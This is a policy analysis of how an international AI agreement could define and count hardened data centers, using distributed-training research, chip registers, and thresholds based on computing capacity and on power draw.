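In conventional training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. At each step, every group computes a gradient, a list of adjustments that would improve the model on the data that group just processed. The groups average their gradients and apply the result, so they all begin the next step with identical copies. One slow group delays all the others, and the links between groups must carry an update for the whole model at every step.

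Google researchers relaxed this requirement with a method called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy for H steps without consulting the others, then reports how far its parameters have moved. With M sites, the shared update is the average of these movements:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

Here θ_start is the set of parameters all sites started from, and θ_m is the set site m reached. A second optimization step treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model, and every site then receives the new version. Total traffic falls by a factor of H.

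In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) also removed the need for sites to wait for one another. A central program merges updates from whichever sites have sent them, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and returns the result while the sites keep training. The experiments divided the model into 24 pieces and exchanged one at each step, so a full exchange took 24 steps.

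A rough calculation shows how this affects a bandwidth test. If a model has one trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each, and a step lasts ten seconds, sending every parameter at every step would require 1,600 Gbit/s from each site. Spreading one full exchange over 24 steps would reduce this to about 67 Gbit/s. Spreading it over 100 steps would reduce it to 16 Gbit/s, putting a link between two sites below the 25 Gbit/s line even without compressing the data.

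Companies have already trained leading models across more than one site, though apparently over fast private links. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) quote Google's report on its first Gemini models, which says the company connected groups of 4,096 chips in multiple data centers and kept them synchronized in the usual way. Outside estimates range from 12 to 19 groups, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 of Google's own chips. Slides from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as further examples and show a Google data center region in Iowa and Nebraska that spans about 100 kilometers.

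These disclosures leave out most of what a treaty inspector would want to know. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that Google has not made clear how many sites it used for the first Gemini model or how far apart they were. It also quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers.

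### How far low-communication training scales

The experiments with slow links are much smaller. *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) summarizes the early ones. The first DiLoCo tests used models of 60 million to 400 million parameters on at most eight chips. A later system, Photon, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters at as many as five sites on different continents, but each site had only one or two H100s. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a system for models above 100 billion parameters and claims that its model was the largest trained on decentralized clusters up to that time.

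In the most careful comparison with conventional training, Douillard and colleagues' method matched it for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. In one test, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens (word fragments) averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for the conventional version, and its training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The team used only thousands of physical chips, so its results for failures among 1.2 million chips come from a simulation.

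The decoupled method also lost little efficiency. In another of the team's experiments, a 2-billion-parameter model had four times as many chips for half of its training work. With no losses, the extra chips would cut training time to 62.5 percent of the original. The decoupled method cut it to 62 percent, compared with 80 percent for the conventional method.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondhand account, reports that the method also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, with no loss of quality on standard benchmarks. If that is accurate, the links were well below the MIRI draft's threshold.

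These figures don't show what would happen at the scale a treaty is meant to address. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the trillion-token run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform over 8,000 times as many operations in a month at full speed. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) also warns that researchers had mostly compared how well models predict text, and had done much less testing of how they perform after fine-tuning, the further training that prepares them for particular tasks. Douillard and colleagues say their method does not hinder such later training.

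Some evidence suggests the results will hold for larger models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites work in which the method became more effective as models grew and sometimes outperformed conventional training. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov outline a ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but they expect developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

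Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* considers groups that pool computers over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI finds frontier-scale training technically feasible for them but thinks they are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. A government that already owned the chips would not face that obstacle, which is the main one Epoch AI identifies.

### Twenty small sites in place of one large one

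An example from Scher and Thiergart can be used to test each possible definition of a single facility. A state that wants 100,000 H100s spreads them over twenty data centers with 5,000 each. Each site performs 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Together, the twenty sites perform 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and draw 120 megawatts, the same as a single site with all the chips.

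Some of that capacity would go to waste, but perhaps not much. Scher and Thiergart suppose, for the sake of argument, that the split run costs 30 percent more than a centralized one, which they think a state determined to cheat could easily afford. If the whole penalty were lost speed, a 30-day run would take 39 days, or the state could build six more sites and finish on time.

Compare this arrangement with a single campus that has the same number of chips in twenty rooms, five to a building. Under the illustrative threshold of 50,000, the results are:

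| Unit counted | One campus with four buildings | Twenty separate sites |
|---|---|---|
| Room | 5,000 chips, outside the limit | 5,000 chips, outside |
| Building | 25,000 chips, outside | 5,000 chips, outside |
| Campus | 100,000 chips, inside | 5,000 chips, outside |
| Linked network | 100,000 chips, inside | 100,000 chips, inside if the link is proven |
| Operator | At least 100,000 chips, inside | At least 100,000 chips, inside if one operator controls all the sites |

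Executive Order 14110 would not have covered the twenty sites, because its threshold applied to a single datacenter. At 16-bit precision, it would not have covered the single campus either. Its threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s, roughly 1 percent more than the campus has. The MIRI draft covers each of the twenty sites separately because its size limit is low.

Splitting the chips also protects them. If a missile destroys one of the twenty sites, 95 percent of the capacity remains, and the other sites keep training using the decoupled method. Google designed the method to cope with broken hardware, but it would work much the same way after an attack. Like a spare site, the split gives much of the protection of a bunker without any hardened buildings. A treaty that counted each site separately would allow such a split, and would encourage it by exempting the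 smaller sites.

More sites give a rival more chances to find one. If it had a 10 percent chance of finding each of the twenty sites in a given year, independently of the others, it would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that year (1 − 0.9²⁰). But under a campus-based clause, it would have found only a lawful data center with 5,000 chips. The discovery would be evidence of a violation only if the clause added linked sites together and the rival could show that this one belonged to a larger group.

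The MIRI draft forbids states to break up or reassign chips to evade its rules. A hardening limit could use the same wording, but that wording would have the same problem as the SALT ban on deliberate concealment, because it depends on why a state split its chips. Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt example spreads a training run over many sites to find enough electricity. A state caught with twenty small sites could give the same explanation, and it might be true. A rule that counts linked sites together, whatever the reason for building them, avoids this argument.

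### Tracking chips or tracking sites

Scher and Thiergart conclude from examples like this one that an agreement should mainly track AI chips from the factory onward instead of looking for data centers. They expect that a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. Its cooling equipment need not stand out, and around 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a 6-megawatt site would attract little notice. A state could also power the site off the public grid. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.

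Scher and Thiergart next argue that most data centers are irrelevant. A rule requiring states to declare every site above 5 megawatts would include government buildings that run classified networks, which no state wants foreigners to inspect. They cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data center electricity was used for work other than AI. That figure dates from 2024 and the AI share has probably risen since, but a search for data center buildings would still find many with no AI chips in them.

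Finally, chips are easier to track at their source. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants matter for AI chips, so inspectors could record new chips as they left the factory and then watch for resale and smuggling. Chips already in use are harder to track because someone has to find them first. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement should monitor both chips and data center construction, and that monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where fewer people are trying to cheat. They have more confidence in monitoring chips when the agreement is between rival states.

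Their argument concerns limits on what chips do, such as a cap on the size of training runs, whereas a limit on hardening concerns the walls, roofs and rock around the chips. A rival could learn from a list of serial numbers how much computing power a state had, but not whether any of it was underground.

The list of sites would therefore have to come from the chip register. The register in the MIRI draft comes close to allowing this. Each state would declare the location, type, quantity and connections of the AI chips in its covered clusters, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Because the threshold would apply to the whole network, officials would add up the chips at the twenty-site state's linked addresses, find 100,000, and place every site under the hardening limit's restrictions on roofs and burial.

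A minimum size per site would keep a rack of servers in a hospital off the list. But if the minimum were 1,000 chips, the state could stay below it by using 101 sites with about 990 chips each. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by forbidding states to house AI chips in so many places that nobody can monitor them all. A hundred small sites would also be expensive to staff and connect, though none of the published experiments shows how much efficiency a run would lose across that many.

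The register would also need exact addresses, which one of the more attractive ways to track chips may not provide. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. The method may reveal only a chip's general area, so a state need not disclose the exact site. That may be enough to show that a chip has not left the country, but it cannot show whether the chip is in an industrial park or inside a nearby mountain. Inspectors would have to visit, or the state would have to declare the address.

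A chip register would also reveal a bunker too late. A state could spend years excavating a site and installing power and cooling before the first chips arrived and the site appeared in the register. By then the hardening would be complete, and 14 days' notice would give the rival little time to respond. The treaty could forbid states to move registered chips into a hardened site, but a state that had decided to break the agreement could still move them all at once. To catch the bunker during construction, the rival has to watch buildings, which Scher and Thiergart hoped to rely on less.

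Some important equipment would never appear in the register. In the system that Douillard and colleagues built, the central program that merges the sites' work runs on ordinary processors, so the building that houses it could be small and contain no AI chips. Without that building, the twenty sites would stop combining their progress until the state restarted the program elsewhere. A state could put the building under a mountain without moving any registered chips. To cover such a building, the clause would have to include facilities that coordinate a covered network as well as those that hold its chips.

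Governments have combined the two kinds of list before. The MIRI draft notes that the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) came with a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams for all declared strategic arms. An AI register could also be kept from the public, but the rival government would still receive the addresses of sites it might attack. Under the MIRI draft's size limit of 16 chips, the list would include universities and small firms. A higher threshold for the network and a sensible minimum for each site would keep most of these institutions off the list.

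## Setting a threshold on computing capacity

Once officials have added up the chips at a site or a group of linked sites, they need a threshold to compare the total with. Existing laws and treaty drafts set some thresholds for training runs and others for clusters. A limit on buildings needs a threshold for clusters.

### Training totals and installed speed

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold on the computation used to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company that offers the model then has extra duties to test and secure it. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Neither figure measures the capacity of the facility where the model was trained, which goes on to other work after the training run ends.

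A limit on hardening has to apply to a facility, usually before it starts operating. An engineer designing the roof of a data center knows roughly how many chips will go under it, but nobody knows which models a tenant will train there three years later. A threshold on training compute also leaves out inference. Running the thousands of copied AI researchers that worry Hendrycks and colleagues would take a great deal of installed capacity, measured in FLOP/s, but would add nothing to the training total. Executive Order 14110 set thresholds for both capacity and training compute, and required companies to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

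A simple formula connects the two measures:

time = total FLOP / (chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization)

A large training run plausibly achieves 40 percent of its chips' rated speed, a share called utilization. At that utilization and 16-bit precision, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days. A site with 5,000 H100s would need about 1.6 years, though it could pass the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in two months.

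A drafter can also use the formula to choose a threshold. The threshold would be about 32,500 H100s to cover every site that could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run within 90 days, or about 8,000 to cover every site that could finish one within a year. The right window depends on how long a rival needs to notice a run and decide how to respond, which intelligence agencies are better placed to judge than engineers.

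### What counts as an H100-equivalent

Chips calculate faster when they use fewer bits for each number, so a threshold in FLOP/s is ambiguous unless the treaty specifies a precision. Executive Order 14110 specified none for its cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, but only about 50,500 at 8-bit precision, where each H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's data sheets usually quote twice that speed, which assumes a shortcut called sparsity that skips some multiplications by zero. At the quoted speed, about 25,300 H100s are enough. A campus with 100,000 H100s therefore falls just short of the order's threshold at 16-bit precision but reaches almost four times the threshold at 8-bit precision with sparsity.

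In its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision without sparsity because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs now work that way. At that precision, the 29-day run would take about 15 days if utilization stayed the same. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines the unit at 16 bits. The two definitions give the same count for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but different counts for a chip whose designers improved only its 8-bit arithmetic.

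The MIRI draft also gives a second measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores almost the same on this measure at either precision, so it is a safer basis for a treaty than plain FLOP/s. Under the draft, a training run's total is the higher of its 16-bit equivalent and the number of operations actually performed, so a developer gains nothing by changing format.

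The type of chip can affect a facility's measured capacity more than the precision does. In a table compiled around mid-June 2026, Epoch AI put Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, northern China, at 130,000 H100-equivalents. A copy of Epoch AI's data that Globaia (2026) published in September lists 213,211 Nvidia H20 chips there and a capacity of 31,885 H100-equivalents. Nvidia made the H20 slow enough to meet US export rules but gave it 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the H100's 80. The MIRI draft accepts memory as an alternative to speed, and by that measure Zhangbei would equal about 256,000 H100s. The memory figure may better indicate how many copies of a large model the site could run.

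### Where the published thresholds come from

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only four name a computing threshold. One of the four sets a threshold only for the total computation used in training. The three with thresholds for clusters are MIRI's draft and two 2025 plans for holding back superintelligence, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. Each of the two plans has a lower threshold for licensing and a higher one for prohibition.

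| Source | Threshold | Consequence of exceeding it | H100s needed at 16-bit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility | 16 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | License | 101 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | License | 1,010 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Prohibition | 10,100 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Prohibition | 101,000 |
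| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second | Report to the government | 101,000 |

The highest of these is more than 6,000 times the lowest, mainly because the proposals restrict different things. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The draft calculates that 16 H100s, at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. An undeclared cluster just under the threshold could therefore complete a small run that should have been monitored, but would be impractically slow for a forbidden one.

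The drafters also give practical reasons for the threshold. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce. The drafters think inspectors could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. They accept that even a threshold of 16 will be hard to enforce, and say the threshold might have to fall to 8.

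Because of that difficulty, they offer an optional staged version. States would declare and consolidate every data center above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, then every one above 10,000 in the next 30. The threshold would keep falling as intelligence services improved their methods. But this would give owners of smaller clusters time to hide them. The drafters cite the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for matching a treaty to what states can detect. It left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

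### Why a limit on fortification needs a higher threshold

MIRI's threshold is low because it enforces a cap on training. At the drafters' assumed speed, 16 H100s would take 200 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so no rival needs the ability to bomb such a cluster. MIRI's draft also lets a company above the threshold keep running its chips if it accepts monitoring, whereas a limit on hardening would require the company to leave its building open to attack.

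The low number also makes structuring harder, but a hardening limit that counts linked sites together does not need a low threshold for that.

The smallest data center that satellites can reliably find sets a rough minimum for the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that this is about 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody has tried to conceal the site. They rely on one study, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. A state that tried to hide a site might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult. A clause could still cover smaller sites, but the parties would depend on each other's declarations to know about them.

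### How many sites each threshold would cover

No public source counts all the world's large AI sites. The best partial count comes from Epoch AI, which uses satellite images, permits and company statements. The June figures below are a tally of the sites in its mid-June table, using the revised estimate for Zhangbei.

| Threshold in H100-equivalents | Tracked sites above it, mid-June 2026 | Tracked sites above it, late November 2026 |
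|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | At least 44 |
| 100,000 | 25 | At least 25, probably around 30 |
| 1 million | 0 | 2 |

The November count for the 10,000 threshold includes four sites that appear in Globaia's copy but not in the June table, among them a CoreWeave site in Norway with 50,773 H100-equivalents. The estimate of 30 assumes most of the construction due by November finished on time. The two sites above 1 million, according to Epoch AI's figures for late November, are SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,475,000, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1,019,000.

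All these counts are minimums because Epoch AI's database is incomplete. By late November it covered 99 data centers, many more than in June, though some may not have been running yet. Epoch AI estimates that the database held 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early November, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that American sites are generally included only if they will eventually need about 100 megawatts, so smaller ones are the most likely to be missing.

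A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how many sites the table could be missing. The tracked sites had a combined capacity of 13.9 million H100-equivalents at the start of September, according to Globaia. If this was 45 percent of the world's total, about 17 million more were elsewhere. Even if all of that capacity were in sites of exactly 100,000 H100-equivalents, only about 170 more sites would meet a threshold of 100,000. The real number must be far smaller, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first. For a threshold of 10,000, the upper limit is about 1,700 more sites, so the worldwide total could well be in the hundreds.

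Nobody has published a figure for how many of these sites mainly serve customers. Epoch AI does not separate training from inference, often cannot tell who uses a site, and notes that a single data center may run many workloads at once or be split among several users. Knowing the user would not show whether a site mainly serves customers. Of the sites above 100,000 in the June table, all but two had an AI developer listed as owner or user, and those developers both train models and sell access to them. The exceptions were CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, and DayOne's in Nusajaya, Malaysia. Even Colossus 2 has three listed users, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. A capacity threshold therefore identifies sites that could support a dangerous project, many of which will be running models for customers.

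A threshold of 100,000 would also create a diplomatic problem. More than 20 American sites would exceed it, while Zhangbei, the only Chinese site in the June table, would fall below it at its revised capacity. Zhangbei would also fall 2 percent short of the 32,500 that the 90-day window produced, though that gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Epoch AI's coverage of China is thin, and China probably has other large sites. But American negotiators would hardly accept a limit that, on public evidence, bound only their own companies. They would probably press for a lower threshold or one that also counted memory.

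### How a fixed number ages

The largest sites are growing quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024, a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have covered only the world's largest known site, Colossus 1. By late November 2026, the largest site had almost 15 times that capacity.

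Supercomputer export controls became outdated in the same way. In the 1990s the United States rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, exporters needed a license to sell a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in a group of countries that included China and Russia. Ordinary business servers soon became that fast, and buyers could also link several weaker machines. The government raised the threshold to 6,500 in 1999, to 12,500 and then 28,000 in 2000, to 85,000 in January 2001, and to 190,000 a year later, 95 times the original. In 2006 it replaced MTOPS with another measure.

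The Commerce Department tried again in October 2022, when it defined a supercomputer for new controls on sales to China. The system had to perform at least 10¹⁷ operations per second at 64-bit precision, or twice that at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, a cube about 35 feet on each side. By Nvidia's rating for standard 32-bit arithmetic, about 3,000 H100s would qualify. Colossus 2 now has nearly 500 times that many H100-equivalents.

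Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because developers need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability. The MIRI draft uses an estimate that the requirement falls threefold a year, so the clusters that inspectors have to watch shrink at the same rate. The estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the requirement halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. After a similar jump, which might come with little warning, a threshold of 100,000 would have to fall to about 14,000 to remain equally strict.

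Suppose a treaty starts with a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents and the parties revisit it after three years. To keep covering every site that could train a model as capable as one trained at the original threshold, they would have to lower it to about 3,700. The confidence interval in the study by Ho and colleagues gives a range of roughly 700 to 17,000. To keep the threshold at the same fraction of the largest site's capacity, they would have to raise it to 1.6 million at the nine-month doubling time, or 3.5 million at the seven-month one.

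The choice between these depends on what the limit is for. A training cap has to fall with the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model, because the model is dangerous however little computing it takes. A limit on hardening is mainly meant to reassure rivals that nobody can pull ahead at a protected site, and a site far below the frontier poses little risk of that. This is a reason to raise the threshold over time. The reason is weaker if the main fear is that a state will lose control of a superintelligent system, because a small site that could build one would endanger everyone. But lowering the threshold to 3,700 would put it below the size that satellites can reliably find, and a treaty between rivals should avoid depending on a number that neither can check.

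### Revising the number

A fixed schedule is the easiest method for builders, since a company can look up the threshold for any future year before it starts construction. But the parties would have to predict growth correctly. A threshold that started at 100,000 and doubled every seven months would reach 38 million after five years, while one that doubled every nine months would reach 10 million. If growth stopped because of a shortage of power or money, either schedule would soon exempt every site in the world.

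Another method ties the threshold to the largest known cluster, which avoids forecasting. Ten percent of the largest would have been about 76,000 in late May 2026, when Meta's Prometheus site was the largest, and 147,500 six months later. But a company planning a site of 120,000 could not have known whether the limit would apply. Even builders' schedules are unreliable. In its June table, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach 1 million by October 1, but in late November it put the site at 770,000.

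A state could also exploit this method by building one enormous site in the open, which would raise the threshold and leave the state free to put its smaller sites underground. An American company's expansion would likewise loosen the limit on China. If the largest cluster were secret, the threshold would be too low, and the state that hid it would have imposed extra restrictions on its rival. Estimation error adds to the uncertainty, because Epoch AI usually derives a site's computing capacity from its power, and it says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

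The MIRI draft gives the job of adjusting thresholds to a technical body. Its director-general could change the training thresholds or the size of a covered cluster immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The draft also schedules a review conference every three years. If the computing requirement keeps falling threefold a year, it would fall 27-fold between conferences, so the director-general would probably use the emergency power regularly.

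Thirty days suits a rule on software better than a rule on buildings, because a company can stop a training run in an afternoon but can't dig up a buried data center in a month. If the body lowered the threshold from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 50,000, a site with 80,000 would be in breach even though its concrete roof was legal when built. For a hardening limit, a temporary order could instead halt new protective construction at the affected sites while the governments decided what to do about the protection already in place.

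The parties could avoid forced demolition by judging each building against the threshold in force when construction began. But a site's capacity can grow after it is built, because operators replace chips much more often than walls. Globaia counts each of Nvidia's newer B300 chips as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. A hardened site that opened with 80,000 H100s could therefore exceed 200,000 H100-equivalents after a one-for-one replacement, with no change to the building that a satellite could see. The treaty would have to prohibit hardened sites from installing capacity that takes them above the threshold, as well as prohibiting sites already above it from hardening.

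With that rule in place, the threshold would rise modestly each year on a set schedule unless a joint commission agreed to change it. Builders would have a number to plan with, and a deadlock in the commission would not freeze the threshold at its 2026 level.

### Capacity that a count can miss

A clause that counts only installed chips would miss any that a state keeps in storage. An operator could run 60,000 chips in a hardened building, store another 60,000 in crates next door, and connect them after withdrawing from the treaty. The same wording would exempt a new bunker until its first chips were switched on. An empty site can gain capacity quickly. Epoch AI's June table listed the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi at zero capacity, with 250,000 H100-equivalents due in December 2026 and 2 million by 2028. The treaty should count whichever is higher, the chips on the site or the number the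 building can hold when full.

MIRI's draft covers stored chips by counting broken, surplus and decommissioned ones as working until inspectors certify their destruction. The same rule in a hardening limit would cover a distributor's warehouse if it held enough chips. The distributor would lose little, since it doesn't need a hardened building. Chips that no government has declared are a more serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, but about a million chips would still be unaccounted for, enough for several sites above any threshold discussed here.

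Manufacturers can also design chips to fall outside a legal definition. The US export rules of October 2022 covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections, and sold it legally in China until the Commerce Department dropped the connection test a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming processors and ordinary computer processors out of their analysis, and a treaty that did the same would let a state fill a bunker with those processors. The MIRI draft includes any hardware that owners could effectively repurpose for AI and adds up its speed, so nobody has to decide whether a particular product is an AI chip. The drawback is that the draft would also cover some scientific supercomputers.

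Rented capacity is harder to deal with, because a state can use chips it neither owns nor houses. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a system's location does not necessarily show who uses it, since many are available remotely through cloud services. If only the United States and China signed the treaty, a company in a third country could build a hardened data center and rent it to either of them without breaking any rule. DayOne's site in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in June and no publicly identified user. MIRI's drafters consider banning non-members from renting chips inside member states, but a hardening limit would also need members to promise not to use hardened capacity above the threshold in non-member states. A rival would struggle to verify that promise, since the evidence would be in a cloud company's billing records.

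## Setting a threshold on power draw

A rival can often see how a cluster gets its electricity, even though it may never see the billing records that show who rents the cluster. Utilities meter the supply, and a large site usually needs permits for its grid connection or generators. Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, which stand outdoors. Builders install much of this equipment before the chips arrive, so it could expose a bunker earlier than a chip register would. A threshold in megawatts (MW) also avoids the argument over number formats and covers both gaming processors and H100s.

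The drawback is that power draw measures computing capacity only indirectly. The same number of megawatts can mean very different numbers of chips, depending on where on the site the power is measured and how efficient the chips are.

### What "power" can mean

People commonly describe a data center's capacity by either its IT load, which is the power its electrical systems can supply to computing equipment, or the grid connection its owner requests. The two figures can differ by more than a factor of two, because the connection also has to cover cooling and a safety margin. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between them and adopts a rough estimate that data centers use only about half of their grid connections on average, because operators keep spare supply for faults and maintenance. Its central forecast for 2030 works out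 at an average draw of 74 gigawatts for all American data centers, with connections for 148 gigawatts.

Epoch AI divides a site's peak power draw into layers. A server with Nvidia's GB200, which is newer than the H100, needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips. Switches and other equipment outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4. The site's peak draw is therefore 2.44 times that of its AI chips, so about 40 percent of the electricity reaches the chips.

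The share is lower still for the H100. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts for each 700-watt chip. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s in such servers, and Epoch AI's other two multipliers apply. Suppose also that it draws 150 MW on average, uses half of its grid connection, and will later add a second building of the same size. Against a threshold of 150 MW, the results are:

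| What the treaty measures | Power | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips alone | 70 MW | No |
| Servers | 128 MW | No |
| IT load | 145 MW | No |
| Whole site at peak | 203 MW | Yes |
| Grid connection | 300 MW | Yes |
| Grid connection if on-site turbines replace 200 MW of it | 100 MW | No |
| Whole site at peak, including the planned building | 407 MW | Yes |

The owner could put this site under concrete if the treaty's threshold applied to IT load, but not if it applied to whole-site power. Whole-site power also depends on the climate. The same computers need less cooling in Norway than in Texas, so a Norwegian builder could install more of them before reaching the threshold.

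A threshold based on planned capacity would apply before construction starts, but many planned facilities are never built. The IET, a British engineering institution, reports that 140 proposed data centers in the UK could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. Some will almost certainly never open. Applying the limit only once the power is on would be worse, because a state could finish a bunker first.

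Actual consumption is easy to meter, but it depends on what the chips are doing. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server uses 20 percent of its rated power. In their central forecast for 2030, servers run at 80 percent of their computing capacity in training and 20 percent in inference. If power rises in a straight line between idle and full load, the same server would average 84 percent of its rated power in training and 36 percent in inference. A threshold on consumption would therefore cover training sites before commercial inference sites. But a state could stay under the threshold by running a hardened cluster lightly for years, then start training on it the day it left the treaty.

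The best of these measures for a hardening limit is probably the IT load that a site could support when complete, whatever the source of its electricity. It tracks the number of chips more closely than whole-site power does, and it doesn't change when an operator buys turbines or leaves servers idle. The other state would still have to estimate it from cooling equipment and substations, or send inspectors to read the ratings on the electrical equipment inside.

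### Converting megawatts into chips

The conversion is simple once the treaty specifies the measure:

chips = site power / (power per chip × overhead)

Published power figures often leave out part of the overhead. A figure of 1.275 kilowatts per H100, or about 130 MW for 100,000 of them, covers the servers but not the cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, but the Nvidia data sheet they cite for the same kind of server implies nearly 13 MW. The difference looks like rounding. It doesn't matter in a rough estimate of what satellites can find, but in a treaty it would change the number of permitted chips by about a quarter.

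The number of H100s a facility can run under a power threshold depends on which power draw the threshold covers. A 10 MW threshold allows about 14,300 H100s if it covers the chips alone, 7,800 if it covers the servers, 6,900 if it covers the total IT load, and 4,900 if it covers the whole site.

Chips also differ in how much computing they do per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports up to 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt for the H100 at 16-bit precision and up to 2.1 trillion for Meta's MTIA chip. A company with the Meta chip could install 50 percent more computing capacity under the same limit on chip power.

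A power threshold overstates the computing power of less efficient chips, which matters when a treaty compares American and Chinese sites. The 213,000 or so H20s at Alibaba's Zhangbei site have the computing power of only about 32,000 H100s, but at Nvidia's rating of 400 watts each they can draw 85 MW, the same as 122,000 H100s. A threshold set at the power draw of 100,000 H100s would therefore cover Zhangbei, while one set at their computing power would not. American negotiators might like that result, but China could fairly reply that its companies bought an inefficient chip because US export rules kept them from buying better ones.

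### How efficiency moves the threshold

A fixed power threshold allows more computing capacity each year as chips become more energy-efficient. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* measures chips alone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* includes the power of the whole data center and finds a slower gain of 34 percent a year between 2019 and 2025. The 34 percent figure compares theoretical peak speed with peak power, and neither paper's figure measures how efficiently operators run their machines.

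More recent figures for the largest sites imply a slightly faster rate, with computing capacity per watt growing by about 43 percent a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months over almost the same period. However, Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision, where recent chips have improved most.

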